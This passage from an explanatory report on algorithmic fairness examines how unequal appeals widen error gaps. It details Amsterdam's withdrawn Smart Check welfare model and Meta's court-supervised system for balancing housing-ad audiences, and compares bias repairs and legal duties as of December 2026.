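In the earlier benefits example, unequal appeals widened an existing gap. They can also create a gap where error rates are equal, because people differ in whether they find out about a mistake, understand the reason and manage to appeal. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 500 people in each of two equally sized groups, A and B. It writes to everyone in one language, and fewer people in Group B can read the letter or find an adviser.

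| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 500 | 500 |
| Learn enough to object | 450 | 250 |
| Appeal | 270 | 100 |
| Win | 216 | 80 |
| Still wrongly refused | 284 | 420 |

Both groups have the same error rate and win 80% of their appeals, so an auditor who checked only those two figures would find no disparity. Yet Group B has almost 50% more uncorrected mistakes than Group A. If the office explained its decisions equally well to both groups but Group B's other disadvantages remained, 144 of its members would win their appeals and 356 would still lack the benefit. Better letters would therefore close almost half the gap, and help with appeals would have to close the rest.

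In practice, appeals also work differently for different people, as they do for the owners of cheap and expensive homes in Cook County. Dutch parents faced officials who could demand more proof and courts that accepted the all-or-nothing rule. In a speech that the Tweede Kamer (2024) published when the inquiry delivered its report, the speaker said that fighting the system had been hopeless almost from the start.

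Job applicants often don't get as far as objecting. Claims Journal cites experts who think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know when employers use it. The only direct effect of the court's preliminary approval in the Workday case was to let the court notify people that they could join. Those people must now show that the software scored them, but applicants can't see which features an employer had switched on.

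Even a successful appeal may come too late to prevent lasting harm. Suppose two families each receive a wrongful tax demand for €10,000 and win their appeals after three years. One pays from savings and gets the money back. The other borrows the money at 15% a year and pays €4,500 in simple interest. If the second family also misses rent payments while it waits, a landlord may count them against it long after the appeal succeeds.

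A shared system could make some mistakes easier to correct. If a technical fault spoiled an applicant's results on the pymetrics games, correcting the stored results once would fix the data used for every later recommendation, whereas an appeal to a single employer might change only that employer's decision. But the applicant would have to know that the employers used the same vendor, and the vendor would need a procedure for handling requests from people who aren't its customers.

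## What has led to repair and whether it worked

A successful appeal corrects one decision but doesn't change the system that produced it. Organisations sometimes repair the system too, though few publish enough figures to show whether the repair worked. Amsterdam and Meta are two exceptions. Amsterdam tested a welfare model against the city's own definition of fairness, corrected the model and then withdrew it in 2023. Meta changed how it distributes housing advertisements after the US government sued it.

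### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

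In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer residents would face debt collection. Staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

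The city also did most of what ethics guidelines recommend. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, paid the consultancy Deloitte for a review, and chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. It consulted a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, who persuaded the city to use fewer variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the council wrote that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with it.

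### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the city's figures for the first version of the model. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code through a public records request and had the city run tests on its behalf.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
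| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were in order (the third row), they were 70% more likely. The results differ because city staff had labelled more of the non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating (about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, working back from the table), which left a smaller share who could be wrongly flagged. The city admitted that these labels involved subjective judgement. If staff had been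 too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags would have counted as correct and the true gap would have been larger.

Someone who wanted to defend the model could have quoted the last row, where Dutch applicants do worse.

### The correction and the live test

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers the same way, which organisations rarely do, and found that they made the opposite mistakes.

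To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose staff had marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers could count each marked non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.25, and do the reverse for Western applicants. In the weighted data, 50% of each group would then be marked, and the model would be less likely to link characteristics common among non-Western applicants with errors.

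On past applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap by nationality, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
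| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The live model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff score was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the model greatly overestimated how common errors were. A higher cutoff would have prevented the extra flags, but the low cutoff does not explain why the disparities changed direction.

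Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or 22% more often for women. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.6 percentage points between groups of that size, so a gap of 2.2 points would be weak evidence of bias. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but chance would be an unlikely explanation, so the 22% figure isn't enough to tell whether the model is biased.

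Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have prevented a direct comparison of the two.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

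The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. But the entry still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it judges applications better than staff. It gives the results of the test that went well but doesn't mention the test that led the city to stop.

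### What people learned from Smart Check

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The evidence partly supports him, since the pilot was short and at least one fault had an obvious fix. But in that time the city would have investigated more real applicants while it experimented.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought it should never have tried. He objected to judging people by data on past behaviour, and he had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and don't claim it.

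Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, drew attention to Amsterdam's return to using caseworkers. By the city's own measurements, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did worse under the live model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents. She also thought the council should have debated when profiling is justified, which can't be determined by testing for bias.

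The pilot is good evidence that a correction that passes a test on last year's applicants can still fail on this year's. It is much weaker evidence that no welfare model can be fair, because it tested only one model, with a badly chosen cutoff. It also does not settle the dispute with de Zwart, whose objection would apply even if there had been no gaps.

### How Meta decides who sees an advertisement

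A landlord can advertise a flat to everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software chooses which users see the advertisement. Each time a user opens Facebook, the advertisements aimed at that user compete in an auction:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

If the software predicts that white users are more likely to click on an advertisement for a particular flat, the advertisement will win more of the auctions to be shown to white users, even if the landlord has never mentioned race.

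In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook's advertising could allow discrimination, and Facebook promised to review advertisements. The government sued in June 2022. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* describes the settlement, which the court approved within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also stopped offering one targeting tool for housing advertisements and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

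This system compares two audiences. The first consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. The second consists of the people who were actually shown this advertisement:

variance = ½ × sum, over all groups, of the difference between the group's two shares

If women make up 50% of the first audience and 60% of the second, the shares of women and men each differ by ten points, so the variance is 10%. The system measures the variance repeatedly while the ad runs and raises or lowers bids for particular users to reduce it. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The software that changes the bids does not receive any individual's race or gender.

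In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Meta reports its results every four months to the consultancy Guidehouse, which reviews them. The table shows the targets and the results from two Guidehouse reports, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, and another published in October.

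| Times shown | Variance limit | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 300 or more | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| 300 or more | Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more | Race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 | Race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
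| Over 1,000 | Race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and did so by a wider margin in the second period for all but one target. In late 2023, a software fault left about a tenth of Meta's samples of eligible users with less than three-quarters of the people requested. Guidehouse estimated that the effect was too small to change its conclusion.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the match offers limited reassurance because Meta supplies the totals that Guidehouse checks. Meta also proposed and pays Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the government's consent. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data but did not buy advertisements to see who received them.

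### An independent test of the housing system

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of advertisements, each with the same content, a $20 budget and similar audiences. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switches on Meta's mitigation system. None of the advertisements was about housing, because Meta may reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label.

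In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Part of this result follows from the method. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to look close to the estimate. But the change in who saw the advertisements doesn't depend on that estimate. In one test, the audience for a hair product advertisement was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black with it.

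With the system on, however, the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair product advertisement, both of the groups compared saw less of it. Missing an advertisement for a hair product does little harm, but if the same happens with advertisements for flats, a group could get an equal share of fewer opportunities.

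Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost less, so the loss came from Meta's design rather than from reducing disparities.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's targets. The targets count how often an advertisement is shown rather than how many people see it. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, regardless of how many views it gets. Using about 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company allowed to exempt 19% of its advertisements could exempt 79% of all views by choosing the most viewed ones. They did not show that Meta does this, but the reviewer's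 published coverage figures could not rule it out.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where no agreed targets apply. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. They tested only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences, but the results were very different from those with the housing label.

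The Justice Department announced that court oversight of Meta's housing advertisements would last until 27 June 2026. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists reviewer's reports only up to December 2024, so it does not show whether Meta kept meeting the targets or what it did after that date. If oversight ended on schedule, Meta is now free to decide how much variance to accept in housing advertisements, as it is for job and credit advertisements.

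### What made organisations act

The government settled with Meta in 2022, six years after ProPublica's first report. Meta had already settled with a civil rights group in 2019, but researchers later found that the targeting tools covered by that settlement still produced biased audiences. The 2022 settlement achieved more because it set numerical targets and required regular reports on them.

Amsterdam withdrew its welfare model within months. The city had decided in advance to monitor bias and performance, it had published nothing that depended on the model's success, and a named official could stop the model. Politicians had also seen from the Dutch childcare scandal what might happen if they ignored a bad result. Groot Wassink later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. Journalists explained the failure in detail only after the city had withdrawn the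 model. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Outside researchers prompted the change in what the US health software predicts. In Cook County, a new assessor replaced the old assessment method after studies had shown that it favoured expensive homes.

Lawsuits can also change a system without producing any measurements. In Massachusetts, renters sued SafeRent, whose scores help landlords choose tenants, claiming that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. Under a settlement approved in November 2024, an outside body must validate any new score before SafeRent uses it, as Liu notes. This is stricter than New York's hiring law, which requires an audit but no response to bad results. But Amsterdam's reweighted model would have passed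 a single check before release.

These cases can't show which kind of pressure works best, because they are only the ones that left a public record. A company that found a disparity in an internal review and quietly fixed it would not appear among them.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a law signed in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to run a risk-management programme. Liu describes it as centred on telling people when a system is used, explaining decisions that go against them and offering human review.

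The European Union still plans to require more of high-risk systems, including monitoring after release. Many systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits count as high-risk. The 2024 law set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as these.

US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful if it needlessly disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to avoid relying on the principle as far as possible. The order could not repeal civil rights statutes, so private plaintiffs can still use the principle, as the job applicants suing Workday do. If the government brings fewer cases, more of the enforcement falls to people who have to discover the harm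 and pay for lawyers themselves.

Amsterdam's experience is one of the better arguments for lighter duties. The city completed several impact assessments, and none of them predicted what happened with live applicants. Such paperwork also takes time from other work, as most developers at the industrial software start-up agreed. A legislator could reasonably conclude that a small company should spend that time on its product instead, and give rejected applicants a clear explanation and a person to appeal to.

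An explanation of one decision cannot reveal a disparity that appears only across many. In the earlier benefits example, every refused applicant could receive an honest letter about a missing payslip, and no applicant could tell from their letter that the office made more mistakes with Group B. Finding the disparity requires someone to compare the groups, and the Rotterdam case shows that an organisation may not do so unless it has to.

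Amsterdam's experience is therefore evidence against relying on assessments written before release, but it supports measuring results afterwards, which is how the city found the problem. Meta's experience also supports measurement, since its system performed best in the one area where the company had to report numbers. A law could reduce the paperwork while still requiring measurement. Colorado's new law gives individuals more ways to question a decision but doesn't require comparing results between groups.

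### What each repair fixed

| Repair | Example | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | US health software | Excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, on past data | Undiagnosed illness still lowers a patient's score |
| Replace the model and data | Cook County | Over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago fell by about half | No clear change in the southern suburbs |
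| Reweight the data and retrain | Amsterdam | The gap by nationality almost closed on past applications | It reopened in the other direction in live use |
| Adjust the output during use | Meta | Audiences for advertisements labelled as housing became more balanced | Each advertisement reached fewer people |
| Withdraw the system | Amsterdam | The extra investigations stopped | Caseworkers' own disparities remained |

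The choice of repair depends on where the fault lies. If software predicts cost when it should predict illness, reweighting the patients will not make cost a better measure of need. If the target is sound but the population keeps changing, a one-time correction will go out of date. Meta's system has an advantage here because it measures each audience as it forms and keeps correcting it. Amsterdam could not easily have done the same, because it received a few hundred applications a month and would often have been adjusting to random variation.

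Adjusting thresholds is the cheapest repair for a system that an organisation buys and cannot retrain. In the earlier hiring example, where Group B's scores averaged one point lower, cutoffs of 80 for Group A and 79 for Group B would equalise acceptance rates. But the employer would have to know each applicant's group when deciding, and US law has prohibited different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests since 1991.

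Narla tested this repair on public datasets rather than on systems in use. It reduced the disparity in nine of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points, but increased it in three of the four where the gap had been below five. The repair failed in the other five large-gap cases, but that result reversed when Narla excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. An organisation should therefore check that a gap is real before correcting it. The software also makes some decisions near the cutoff at random, which an applicant could fairly question. Identical runs gave different results until Narla used the same random numbers each time.

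Human review is harder to judge from these cases. In Amsterdam's design, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. This can prevent an automatic refusal. But if reviewers catch mistakes more often for one group than another, they can create a disparity that the model did not have, as unequal appeals can.
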